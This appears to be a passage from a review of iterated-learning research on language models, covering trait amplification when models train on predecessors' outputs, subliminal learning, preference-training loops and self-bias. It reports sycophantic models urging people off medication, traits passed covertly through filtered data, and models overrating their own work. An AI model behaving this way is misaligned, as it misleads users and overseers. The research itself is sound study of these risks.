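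In their coin task, GPT-4 read the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100, and this prediction set the odds for the next ten flips. The chains moved towards either 0 or 100 per cent heads. If this result reflects GPT-4's prior, that prior heavily favours coins that nearly always land on one side or the other.

Cui and Yu's *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* offers another explanation, which is that a model shown seven heads in ten flips might simply predict 70 in 100. The chain would then change only by random drift, as it did with the assistants that copied the rate of compliments exactly. With ten flips per step, only about 28 per cent of the expected variation would survive 12 steps, so most chains would end up at or near all heads or all tails even though the model was not biased towards any coin.

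Changing the starting data distinguishes drift from sampling. A drifting chain that starts with three heads in ten ends at all heads 30 per cent of the time, and one that starts with seven does so 70 per cent of the time, whereas the starting point has no lasting effect on a chain of samplers. Cui and Yu ran this test on six models at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o-mini closely matched the prediction for drift. The starting point did not affect where three other models settled: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around an even split, and Llama-3.1-70B settled towards low rates of heads. GPT-4o nearly always ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting zero heads and so never got stuck at that end. Gemma-2-2B showed the reverse pattern. In the lifespan task, the starting age had no lasting effect on any of the six models.

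The test rules out exact copying, but it cannot show that a model samples, because chains of MAP learners with an informative prior also lose the influence of their starting data. In the lifespan task, a MAP learner would predict the same age at death for every man who had not yet reached that age, so its chains would settle in the same place whatever the first age was. Repeating one prompt many times would be a more direct check. After seven heads in ten coin flips, a sampler with a flat prior would give predictions for 100 flips with a standard deviation of about 14 heads, while a MAP learner would answer 70 every time.

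A chain's endpoint counts as a prior only if the model's predictions are also consistent, meaning that its guesses about hypotheses given data and about data given hypotheses fit a single joint distribution. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) addresses this problem in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. BERT learns to predict each word from all the others, and these predictions are not guaranteed to agree with one another. If the words of a sentence are replaced in a fixed order, the endpoint can depend on which order is used. Choosing the word to replace at random gives a unique endpoint, and the resulting sentences resembled BERT's training text fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 between the frequency ranks of words. Some chains got stuck, and one kept the same sentence for 5,000 rounds until the researchers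 added a small chance of starting again.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) estimates a model's prior without using a chain. The method reads the probabilities that a model gives to a fixed set of answers, and treats the log-odds for each prompt as the sum of a shared prior, the evidence in that prompt, and noise. To test it, Cheng and colleagues gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift of the alphabet had produced them. Random strings favour none of the 26 shifts, yet each model gave clearly higher probabilities to some, and the favoured shifts differed between models. Cheng and colleagues call the prior a summary of behaviour and do not claim that the models reason by Bayes' rule. Their method could still measure the prior in a way that does not depend on the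 choice rule. Comparing that measure with the endpoint of a chain would test whether the chain had returned to the prior or exaggerated it.

### Single steps of learning from a prompt

Both sides of this argument assume that a model updates roughly by Bayes' rule when it reads examples. Theoretical work such as *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) develops this view, but *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) notes that earlier support came from toy domains. Coin flips allow a more direct test because the right answer is easy to calculate.

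Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed language models sequences of flips from biased coins. The models often started with a biased expectation, but with enough examples they updated it broadly as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the remaining errors came from the starting expectation rather than the updating.

*BayesBench* (2026) found larger errors. It gave models 100 flips one at a time, from coins that landed heads 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time, and asked them to predict the next flip. With a flat prior, three heads in four flips should give a probability of 0.67 for heads. The models' predictions mostly moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, and those of larger models often went too close to 0 or 1.

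The overconfidence of the larger models matters for chains, because a model whose probabilities are too extreme will exaggerate majorities even at a temperature of 1. The wording of the task may partly explain this overconfidence. The best way to predict a coin flip is to always name the likelier side, whereas imitating the coin means naming each side as often as it comes up. Models that learn from each other's ordinary text are doing something closer to imitation, so they may not show the same overconfidence.

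### Gradient descent

Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps to make the training text more probable. This looks like maximising. If training also penalises large weights, the weights with the lowest training loss are the MAP choice under a bell-shaped prior. *MCMC* (2025) says that ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which calculates each step from a small random batch of data, searches for a single best set of weights, and that noise must be added to the updates to approximate sampling from the posterior.

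The most probable weights may not give the most probable hypothesis. A hypothesis is a way of behaving, and many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one behaviour comes from a single setting with a posterior probability of 0.2, and another comes from 80 settings with 0.01 each. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice of weights gives the first behaviour, though the second has a total probability of 0.8. A training run that starts from random weights may well end up at one of the 80.

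*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) compared SGD with random sampling of weights for networks that learned a simple logical function. Two variants of SGD arrived at particular functions about as often as one would by drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fitted the training data perfectly. Mingard (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, extended the comparison to a range of networks and datasets. How often training arrived at a function correlated strongly with that function's estimated posterior probability. The remaining differences depended on settings such as the batch size and learning rate. Across many random starts, then, training resembles posterior sampling more than MAP choice of a hypothesis.

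The random batches also add noise to training. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), if this noise had an idealised form, a long run would reach each set of weights with probability proportional to exp(−C/T), where C is the loss that training tries to reduce and T grows with the noise. (T is also called a temperature, but it is separate from the temperature setting used for generating text.) Training samples from the posterior only when T = 1. At lower values it favours the most probable weights, much as a learner with r = 1/T would. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) find in *Almost Bayesian* that, late in training, SGD settles locally into a modified posterior of this kind, which also depends on which regions of the weights training can reach. *From Global to Local* (2025) adds that even algorithms designed to sample a network's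 posterior are not guaranteed to cover all of it, although they recover useful information about the region around them.

Unlike in these experiments, every copy of a fine-tuned language model starts from the same trained weights and usually goes through the data only a few times (three in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*). Without random starts, copies trained on the same data probably vary much less than draws from a posterior would. Ren and colleagues also point out that developers often stop training before a model has fully learned its data, which departs from Bayes' rule. A fine-tuned copy is therefore probably closer to a single best estimate, pulled towards the starting model, than to a random draw.

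For many habits, whether a model samples or maximises would make little difference. A language model learns probabilities, so it can represent a 60 per cent rate of compliments without choosing between always and never. If 60 per cent of 100,000 training replies open with a compliment, a learner with a flat prior has a posterior for the rate with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. A sampler and a MAP learner would therefore adopt almost the same rate. Writing at a temperature of 0.8 would then raise it by 2.4 points, about 15 times that standard deviation. Sampling and maximising differ more when the data leave a model undecided between distinct ways of behaving, such as flattering everyone and praising only good work.

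## Training fresh copies on the predecessor's outputs

Roe and colleagues ran most of their chains by reinitialised training, in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the original model on n examples of a trait, written by a language model. The result is the seeded model.
2. Give the seeded model a set of prompts and collect m responses.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on those m responses.
4. Collect m responses from that copy, and return to step 3.

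Nothing ranks or filters the responses between generations. The researchers varied n and m to see how the amount of data affected the trait.

The experiments used seven traits: "bliss" (a mystical, gushing tone), "lucky" (superstitious optimism), hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment, here meaning advice such as putting a whole bonus into one start-up. In the chat experiments, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B answered people's questions about everyday dilemmas. In the document experiments, four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters wrote free-form continuations of neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition". This kind of text is closer to pretraining data than chat answers are. The document experiments covered only bliss, misalignment and the Nvidia trait.

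GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 test questions per trait, once for the trait and once for coherence. A trait counts as amplified if its score rises by at least 15 points by the fourth generation or later. This rule can miss some growth, because a seeded model that already scores 90 has no room to rise by 15 points, and a bias that adds two points per generation would still fall short after six generations.

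### Most traits held or faded

Seeded traits usually stayed near their starting level or fell back towards the original model's level. With 250 or 1,000 responses per generation, the bliss score in Qwen3-4B stayed roughly constant. Given enough seed examples, the trait lasted at least 20 generations without growing.

Traits grew only when the datasets were small, and a difference of a few seed examples could determine whether they grew. The lucky trait grew when the researchers seeded it with 24 examples and passed on 30 or 40 responses, but with 26 seed examples it faded almost to zero by the sixth generation. Hopelessness, which scored about 2 in the original Qwen3-4B, climbed to between 83 and 99 in chains seeded with 14, 16 or 20 examples, while chains seeded with slightly more or fewer examples collapsed.

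Of 270 document chains, 12 met the criterion for amplification: five for bliss, five for the Nvidia trait and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment both grew clearly when each generation passed on 30 documents, but held steady or faded when it passed on 50.

Roe and colleagues then repeated selected chat settings with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the randomness in training and sampling. When they kept the same seeded model, the trait grew in 43 of 170 chains. Hopelessness accounted for 36 of these, and the other traits grew in only 7 of 110 chains. When they also retrained the seeded model, the trait grew in 1 of 170 chains.

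That last figure partly reflects how hard it was to seed the trait. Fourteen examples of hopelessness brought a seeded model's score to 5, sixteen brought it to 40 and eighteen to 80. Because the score rose so steeply, a retrained model could easily fail to acquire the trait, in which case the chain had nothing to amplify.

Starting each model from its predecessor's weights, as well as training it on the predecessor's outputs, did not make traits grow reliably in these settings. Hopelessness still either grew uncontrollably or collapsed, and a continual version of the document experiment on Qwen3-4B produced no clear growth. Traits grew reliably only in the preference-training experiments, where models also inherited weights.

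### Growth at the cost of coherence

When a trait grew, the text usually deteriorated. The lucky chain reached nearly the maximum score with responses that were mostly repeated good-luck emojis. Llama's hopeless answers became repeated apologies, Qwen's became repeated words or copies of the question, and the misaligned documents became short, repetitive insults.

Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, because a model that becomes extreme also becomes much less useful. It also calls the measure into question, since a string of clovers may score high for luck but is poor evidence that the model's superstitious optimism has grown stronger.

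Sycophancy is a worrying exception because the amplified models remained fluent on the surface, although they repeated stock phrases of praise. They encouraged people who planned to stop their medication or replace surgery with essential oils. A developer who checked only whether the answers were readable could miss the problem.

### A theoretical interpretation

Roe and colleagues did not fit a Bayesian model to their results, so this is an interpretation. If the original model's level of a trait roughly matches the learners' prior, seeding starts the chain above it, and samplers should gradually return to the prior.

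Suppose the prior counts as much as ten training examples, a number chosen only for illustration. In the Beta model, with 30 responses per generation, a trait would keep 18 per cent of its initial distance from the prior level after six generations. It would keep 79 per cent with 250 responses and 94 per cent with 1,000. This resembles the results, in which traits often faded in small datasets and persisted in large ones.

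Another explanation is the amount of training. The researchers updated the weights after every two examples, so 30 examples gave only 15 updates per pass through the data, compared with 500 for 1,000 examples. A fresh copy may still resemble the original model after so few updates. Roe and colleagues describe imitation in these chains as lossy. In this design, lossy copying and a pull towards the prior have almost the same effect, because a copy stays like the original wherever it fails to learn from its predecessor.

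Chance can explain some of the growth. Suppose that the trait score is the share of responses that show the trait, that it starts at 40 per cent, and that each model exactly matches the share in its training data. With 30 responses per generation, random sampling alone would raise the share by at least 15 percentage points by the fourth generation in roughly one chain in five. With 1,000 responses, this would practically never happen.

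Drift is a less convincing explanation for hopelessness, which grew again in 20 of 30 repeats that used the same seeded model and passed only data between generations. The steep response to seed examples may explain why. A model that is hopeless 40 per cent of the time gives about 16 hopeless answers out of 40. If its successor responds as steeply as the seeded model did, getting 18 hopeless answers by chance would push it to about 80 per cent, while getting 14 would leave it at 5 per cent. Intermediate rates would then be unstable, and chains would move quickly towards one extreme or the other. This calculation is rough because the seed examples all showed the trait, whereas the 40 answers mix hopeless and ordinary ones.

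A Bayesian learner that weighs two hypotheses, "hopeless assistant" and "ordinary assistant", would also respond steeply to added examples, because each one multiplies the odds. To go from 5 to 80 per cent over four examples, each example must multiply the odds by about three. Like Smith's samplers who learned from several people, such a learner can exaggerate whatever is common in its data.

These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a weak bias already present in the original model would change. Such a bias starts at or near the prior, where samplers would leave it unchanged and maximisers might strengthen it. Seeding starts the chain with the trait far above that level, so it mainly tests whether the trait declines. A more direct test would skip the seeding, train copies on the original model's own answers, and measure small changes over many repeated chains.

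### Neural networks that learn quantifiers

Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2021), in *Monotone Quantifiers Emerge via Iterated Learning*, started their chains without any seeded tendency. They studied quantifiers, the meanings of words such as "some" and "most". A quantifier is monotone if a true sentence such as "most cats sleep" always stays true when more things sleep, or always stays true when fewer do. "Most" meets the first condition and "few" meets the second. "An even number of" meets neither, since one more or one fewer sleeping cat can make the sentence false. Linguists have proposed that simple quantifiers in every language are monotone or combine monotone ones.

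In the simulation, a small neural network received a description of ten objects, each of which either had a property or lacked it. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such situations. The network gave the probability that its quantifier was true of the situation, then rounded this to yes or no. Each generation had ten networks, each of which learned from a randomly chosen network in the previous generation. The first generation's quantifiers were random. The researchers varied how many judgements each network learned from, between 200 and 1,024, and whether it went through them four or eight times. They ran 20 chains of 301 generations for each combination.

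To measure how close a quantifier Q comes to being monotone, they used

monotonicity = 1 − H(Q | S) / H(Q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so H(Q) is the uncertainty about whether Q is true in a random situation. S records whether Q is true in that situation or in any version of it where fewer of the objects have the property. If Q is upward monotone, knowing S tells you whether Q is true, and the score is 1. "Some" scores 1, "between 3 and 5" scores 0.75 and "an even number of" scores 0.001. A corresponding measure covers downward monotone quantifiers.

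Highly monotone quantifiers emerged consistently, but only with a moderate amount of training. With too little, the networks mostly kept their random initial behaviour. With too much, they copied their predecessors so accurately that change was very slow. By contrast, MAP learners in the language models described earlier produced the most regular languages when they saw the fewest examples. A Bayesian learner with little data relies on its prior, whereas an undertrained network's behaviour still depends on its random initial weights.

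About 79 per cent of the perfectly monotone quantifiers depended on just one of the ten objects, so they worked more like names than like "some" or "most". Carcassi and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they shuffled the objects before the learner saw them, so that the learner could rely only on how many objects had the property. The chains settled either on nearly constant answers or on vague thresholds, such as "more than about four". Only 22 of the 2,048 possible quantifiers that depend on this number alone are monotone, so restricting the learner to counting does not explain the result.

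Untrained networks rarely produce monotone quantifiers, so their behaviour before training would have been a misleading guide to where the chain would end. The same could be true of the original model's behaviour in Roe and colleagues' experiments. The relevant bias is in what the networks learn easily. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) reviews experiments in which networks learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". In a later comparison of a much wider range of quantifiers, the more monotone ones were generally easier to learn.

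Rounding the networks' outputs may have strengthened this bias. A network that gives a probability of 0.51 answers yes every time, so its successor learns a definite yes. Carcassi and colleagues mention, but did not test, an alternative in which networks answer yes in proportion to the probability. In their chains, a learning bias turned random meanings into highly ordered ones, but the same might not happen if the networks sampled their answers.

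### Political bias in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Bias Amplification* that bias grew in GPT-2, a small and now very old language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote 1,518 articles, which became the training data for the next generation, and so on for ten generations. To write each article, the model received the title and then successive 64-token passages from a real article, and predicted the next 64 tokens after each. The researchers measured the political leaning of the generated articles with a separate classifier, trained on other articles from the same collection.

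Before fine-tuning, the classifier rated 46.8 per cent of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9 per cent as centrist. After fine-tuning on the balanced articles, the right-leaning share rose to 53.7 per cent. It reached 67.6 per cent in the sixth generation and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed at roughly a third, so the additional right-leaning articles mainly replaced left-leaning ones.

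The first increase is surprising because it happened before the model had learned from any synthetic text. A Bayesian average of GPT-2's earlier tendency and the new articles should fall between 46.8 and 33.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues generated text deterministically, which may explain part of the difference. Like a temperature near zero, this would favour common patterns at every generation even if the model had learned their frequencies correctly.

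Text quality also fell, and by the tenth generation the output was largely incoherent. The classifier was trained on real news articles, so its ratings of degraded text are less reliable. One example from the first fine-tuned model kept repeating sentences about deportation. The classifier gave it a 99.6 per cent probability of being centrist, although the researchers judged that its framing had moved to the right.

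Keeping a random tenth of the real articles in each round reduced the right-leaning share in the tenth generation to 41.9 per cent, and accumulating all earlier data reduced it to 42.7 per cent. Both methods also protected text quality. Training for five times as many passes slowed the growth of the bias only in the early generations and made the text worse.

In another chain, Wang and colleagues began with centrist articles only. Keeping a tenth of the real articles again protected the quality of the text, but the centrist share rose from 72.9 to 88.2 per cent. They take this as evidence that a bias can grow without model collapse. The bias did grow relative to the first fine-tuned model, but all the human articles in this chain were centrist, so the models were moving closer to the human data. The real articles added in each round probably contributed to this.

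The researchers also argue that bias and loss of quality arise from different parts of the network. Of GPT-2's 9,216 output neurons, 3,243 had weight changes that correlated with changes in bias, 1,033 had weight changes that correlated with changes in quality, and 389 were in both groups. If the two groups were unrelated, about 364 neurons would be in both by chance. The result is therefore compatible with separate causes, but these correlations cannot show which neurons produce either effect.

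Each of the study's six conditions had only one chain, so the variation between runs is unknown. It is also unclear whether each generation started from the original GPT-2. An early version of the paper, reposted on HackerNoon as *Measuring Political Bias in GPT-2*, describes using the synthetic articles to "further fine-tune the model", which suggests that the weights carried over from one generation to the next.

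The three sets of experiments differ in several ways that could affect whether a tendency grows:

| | Roe and colleagues, chats and documents | Carcassi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, balanced start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Trait seeded above the original model's level | Random meanings | Equal numbers of left, centre and right articles |
| Data per generation | From tens of responses to 1,000 | 200 to 1,024 judgements | 1,518 articles |
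| Production | Random sampling | Rounded to yes or no | Deterministic |
| Baseline for growth | Seeded model | Random first generation | First fine-tuned model |
| Main result | Traits mostly held or faded | Strong growth with moderate training | Growth for six generations |

Both studies that report regular growth used deterministic outputs, while Roe and colleagues sampled theirs. This fits the idea that always choosing the most probable output amplifies a model's tendencies, but the studies' starting points differ just as much and could also explain the results. Repeating the quantifier and GPT-2 chains with sampled outputs would help separate the two explanations.

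### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these experiments, the trait that passes between models is plainly visible in the training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can also acquire a trait from data that contain no mention of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows their basic design. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then writes sequences of numbers. The researchers filter out any visible reference to the trait. They then fine-tune a student, initially a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these responses and ask it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

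The student sometimes picks up the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B. It adds that later work found the effect in Gemma-3-4B. The size of the effect varies greatly between traits. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students of a crimson-loving teacher named crimson as their favourite 65 per cent of the time, while students of an owl-loving teacher named owls only 9 per cent of the time.

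A simplified calculation suggests why shared initial weights matter. Let the student have the original weights, and let the teacher's weights differ from them by a small amount δ. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that records how sensitive the output is to each weight. A small step of gradient descent that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by η JᵀJδ, where η sets the size of the step. The part of this change that points towards the teacher's weights is proportional to

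δ · (η JᵀJδ) = η |Jδ|²

This can never be negative, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. Other behaviour that depends on the same weights may change too. If the student started with different weights, its sensitivities would differ from the teacher's and the guarantee would not hold. Even with the same starting weights, the student will not necessarily acquire any particular trait.

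The evidence broadly matches this account. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model. It also cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects, so shared weights are not always necessary.

The calculation does not directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, because the prompt does not change the teacher's weights. The title of *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* suggests a mechanism for this case. The student would learn to reproduce a steering vector, which is a shift in a model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour in a certain direction. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* instead attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small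 set of added weights. If that is right, the effect might be weaker or absent when developers train all the weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the results for its models harder to interpret.

Students can also learn something other than the teacher's preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 53 of 56 students trained only on a teacher's numbers also came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was about as large when the teacher hated the trait as when it loved it. Students of teachers that hated owls or crimson rarely named them as favourites, but still gave these answers a higher probability than the original model did. Students may therefore learn from the numbers that a subject is prominent more reliably than they learn the teacher's attitude towards it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*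 (2026) found that students also pick up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own.

In Bayesian terms, number sequences are evidence about a teacher's preferences if those preferences make some sequences slightly more probable. If each response favoured "this model loves cats" over the alternative by a factor of 1.001, then 10,000 independent responses would multiply the odds by about 22,000. A person reading the numbers would see no connection to cats, but a copy of the teacher might respond to the pattern.

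Reinitialised training starts each model from the same weights, the condition under which this kind of transmission is most likely. Sycophancy might therefore persist in a chain even if every visibly sycophantic answer were removed. However, these experiments cover only one step from teacher to student, and the owl preference was transmitted only weakly, which suggests that some traits would fade quickly over several generations. Others might change into related traits, which a test for the original trait alone would not detect.

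## Selecting outputs and training on preferences

In most of the chains described so far, the next learner trained on every output of the previous model. Developers rarely train models that way. They discard wrong answers, rank candidates and reward the ones people like. This selection can move a chain in a direction that neither drift nor the learners' prior would.

### How a mild preference compounds

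Suppose a model writes half its replies in the warm style and half in the plain style. As before, warm replies open with a compliment nine times in ten and plain ones one time in ten. A filter keeps every reply with a compliment and 90 per cent of the rest. To find its effect, multiply each style's share by the fraction of its replies that pass:

warm: 0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495

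plain: 0.5 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.5 × 0.91 = 0.455

Warm replies now make up 0.495/0.95, or 52.1 per cent, of the training data. If the successor copies this mixture exactly and its replies go through the same filter, the odds of a warm reply rise by another factor of 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09. If this repeats each generation, the warm share reaches 70 per cent after ten generations, 84 per cent after 20 and over 98 per cent after 50.

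In general, a hypothesis's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the rate at which its outputs pass the filter. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the pass rate in place of the likelihood. Each round of filtering therefore shifts weight toward the warm style as new evidence would, although nobody has observed anything new.

Stricter selection increases the bias much faster. If the developer draws four replies to each question and keeps one with a compliment whenever there is one, the share of compliments rises from 50 to 94 per cent in one generation.

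A prior can limit the effect of a filter, but it does so less when each generation learns from more data. For the assistants whose shared prior favours a 60 per cent rate of compliments and counts as much as 1,000 replies, the mild filter raises the rate only to about 62 per cent if each generation learns from 1,000 replies. At that rate, the effects of the prior and the filter balance. If each generation learns from 100,000 replies, the prior has little effect and the rate settles at about 96 per cent.

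### Filters that rule out hypotheses

Ren and colleagues use a simpler filter, which either passes a hypothesis or removes it. Learners then behave as if the removed hypotheses had a prior of zero, and the prior and the choice rule determine how often they use the others. Suppose three hypotheses have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the filter removes the first. A chain of samplers would settle at 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third, while MAP learners could end up using the second nearly all the time.

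A simulation illustrates this with Bayesian learners that name four objects, a circle and a box in each of two colours. Each object can have any of four names, which gives 256 possible languages, and the prior favours languages with short descriptions. One name for everything takes 18 characters to describe, a systematic language with one part for colour and one for shape takes 43, and four unrelated names take 56. Without a filter, the chain of learners ended with one name for everything. The researchers then added a game in which one agent names an object and a copy of that agent guesses the object. Only successful rounds became further training data, which penalised ambiguous names. With the game, the systematic language became dominant because it has the highest prior among the unambiguous languages.

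In the causal-rule task, Ren and colleagues added a check at the end of each generation, done either by the model itself or by an external program. If the rule failed to explain the eight original examples, the model had to revise it. As before, the prompt favoured a rule with the screen off, but a rule with another screen value fitted the examples equally well, so the check could not distinguish between them. The table gives the average number of examples that the final rule explained and how often that rule had the screen off.

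| Model | No check | Self-check | External checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, older version | 4.8 of 8, 70% off | 7.0 of 8, 40% off | 7.7 of 8, 80% off |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | 5.6 of 8, 80% off | 6.6 of 8, 95% off | 7.4 of 8, 100% off |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.4 of 8, 90% off | 7.0 of 8, 60% off | 7.5 of 8, 90% off |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 5.5 of 8, 20% off | not run | 6.5 of 8, 30% off |

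Mixtral broke the instructions too often to check itself. Both checks made the rules more accurate, the external check more so, but the external check left the bias towards "off" as strong as before or slightly stronger. Filtering for accuracy doesn't protect against a bias that doesn't affect accuracy. Self-checking weakened the bias in two models and strengthened it in the third.

Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from reusing the original examples rather than from selection. Both checks used the eight original examples in every generation, while the unchecked chains used them only at the start. Keeping original data is known to stabilise a chain. An experiment that reused the examples in every generation without any check would separate the two effects.

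For the acronym task, the researchers put every acronym into a growing pool and chose which ones the next generation would see. One filter let through only hard acronyms, and another only easy ones.

| Easy acronyms at the start | At the end, no filter | At the end, only hard ones pass | At the end, only easy ones pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 22% | 76% |
| 20% | 94% | 25% | 100% |
| 30% | 93% | 45% | 99% |
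| 40% | 98% | 34% | 100% |
| 50% | 96% | 50% | 99% |

The filter for hard acronyms stopped easy ones from taking over, but their share still rose on average, from 30 to 35 per cent. Ren and colleagues say that the filter pushed the share below its starting level, but their figures show this for only one of the five starting points. Even when models were given only hard acronyms as examples, between a fifth and a half of the acronyms they wrote were easy, because the filter changed the examples but not the models' preference. A developer who relied on such a filter would have to apply it in every generation.

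Filters can also combine. When the researchers favoured easy acronyms that were also long, the final average length was 5.2 to 7.7 letters, compared with 4.0 to 4.4 when they favoured short ones. They warn that a developer who ranks outputs for correctness may not notice another trait, such as conciseness, growing at the same time.

### Preference training and longer answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way of turning rankings into training. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and for each pair it minimises

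−log σ(β × [log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))])

π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to it. The reference is usually the same model before this round of training. The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. The loss falls as the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises relative to the same ratio under the reference model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

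Ren and colleagues applied DPO repeatedly to Llama-2-7B, using prompts from a public dataset of conversations. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, another language model ranked them for helpfulness, and the best and worst became the training pair. Over the rounds, the answers became much longer than the model's answers before preference training, and longer than those from a standard method that doesn't train the model on its own output in rounds. GPT-4 also judged them better increasingly often.

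To limit the growth in answer length, the researchers told the ranking model that it was laconic and preferred concise answers. Answers then grew more slowly and stayed shorter, with little loss of judged helpfulness. Helpfulness fell sharply when the researchers demanded very short answers.

The researchers argue that training amplified a bias in Llama-2's own prior. The ranking model is at least as likely a source, since language models that act as judges tend to score long answers higher. A judge that slightly favours length would make the answers longer each round, just as the filter in the warm-and-plain example spreads compliments, even if Llama-2 had no such bias of its own. This explanation fits well with the finding that changing the judge's instructions slowed the growth. GPT-4 may also favour long answers, so some of the apparent gain in quality could just reflect length.

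### Traits that grow when weights carry over

Roe and colleagues used DPO on Qwen3-4B to test what happens if users consistently prefer the newest model's answers. They tested four of their traits: lucky, bliss, misanthropy and misalignment. The first round used 100 pairs, with examples of the trait as the chosen answers and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. In later rounds, the previous model wrote the chosen answers and the original model still wrote the rejected ones. Each round used between 40 and 160 pairs, and the model trained on them once.

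With continual training, traits often grew. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all. The lucky trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per round, and became extreme in some of them. In the lucky and bliss runs, the first round barely raised the score above the original model's, so the later growth took these traits well beyond their level in the original model.

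The text also stayed more coherent than in the fine-tuning chains. Judged coherence remained fairly high in most lucky runs and fell sharply in only three, all with a small β and 120 or 160 pairs. In the other runs, the number of plausible next words under the model rose along with the trait, so the model had not collapsed into a few stock replies. But by the fourth round, sentences had become very short, and one bliss model comforted a user with strings of lines such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore."

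Lucky and misanthropy scores mostly stayed near the original model's level when every round started again from that model. They rose noticeably only with a constant learning rate and 600 pairs per round, and even then they stopped rising after the second round.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters so much. Let x be the log-odds that the previous model opens with a compliment, minus the same log-odds for the original model. If only one answer in a pair has a compliment, the odds that it is the chosen one are eˣ to 1. The DPO loss is then lowest when the new model's log-odds exceed the reference model's by x/β. A short round of training covers only part of that distance, so call the actual shift c × x. The new value of x is

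c × x with reinitialised training

x + c × x with continual training

Suppose the original model gives compliments 50 per cent of the time, the seeded model does so 55 per cent of the time, and c is 0.5. After six more rounds, the rate is about 91 per cent with continual training and back at 50 per cent with reinitialised training.

In reinitialised training, the original model acts as a fixed prior, and each round has to rebuild the trait from nothing. The trait can grow only if a single round overshoots its target (c above 1), which may have happened in the run with 600 pairs. In continual training, the previous model is both the starting point and the reference, so β limits the size of each step but not the total change over many steps.

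Inheriting weights is not enough to make biases grow reliably, since continual fine-tuning without preferences did not do so in the earlier experiments. A model's own unfiltered outputs already fit it as well as any data could, so training on them does not shift the model on average. Training on preference pairs does, because it rewards whatever distinguishes the newer model from the older one.

Roe and colleagues also ran a version of continual training in which the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back. Traits again grew reliably, so a trait can grow even when the original model is no longer part of the comparison. This setup is closer to how a developer would compare recent versions. By the calculation above, growth in this version would eventually level off if c were below 1, because successive models would differ less and less.

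The researchers, not users, labelled the newer answers as preferred, so the experiment shows what such a preference would lead to, but not whether real users have it. It also used a single small model. The researchers' suggestion that developers limit the number of successive preference rounds is still sensible, since restarting removed most of the growth.

### Models that judge their own outputs

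When a model ranks its own candidate outputs, its biases in writing and judging them can reinforce each other. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this, defines self-bias as the score a model gives its own output minus the score the output deserves.

In the main experiment, models translated sentences into English, listed the errors in their own translations and revised them. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model scored it higher, on a scale from −25 to 0. A human rater marked 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, before and after ten rounds of revision, and found no measurable improvement. But GPT-4 overrated its translations by 8.1 points at the start and by 14.6 at the end. Gemini's overrating rose from 9.6 to 17.6 points, and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9.

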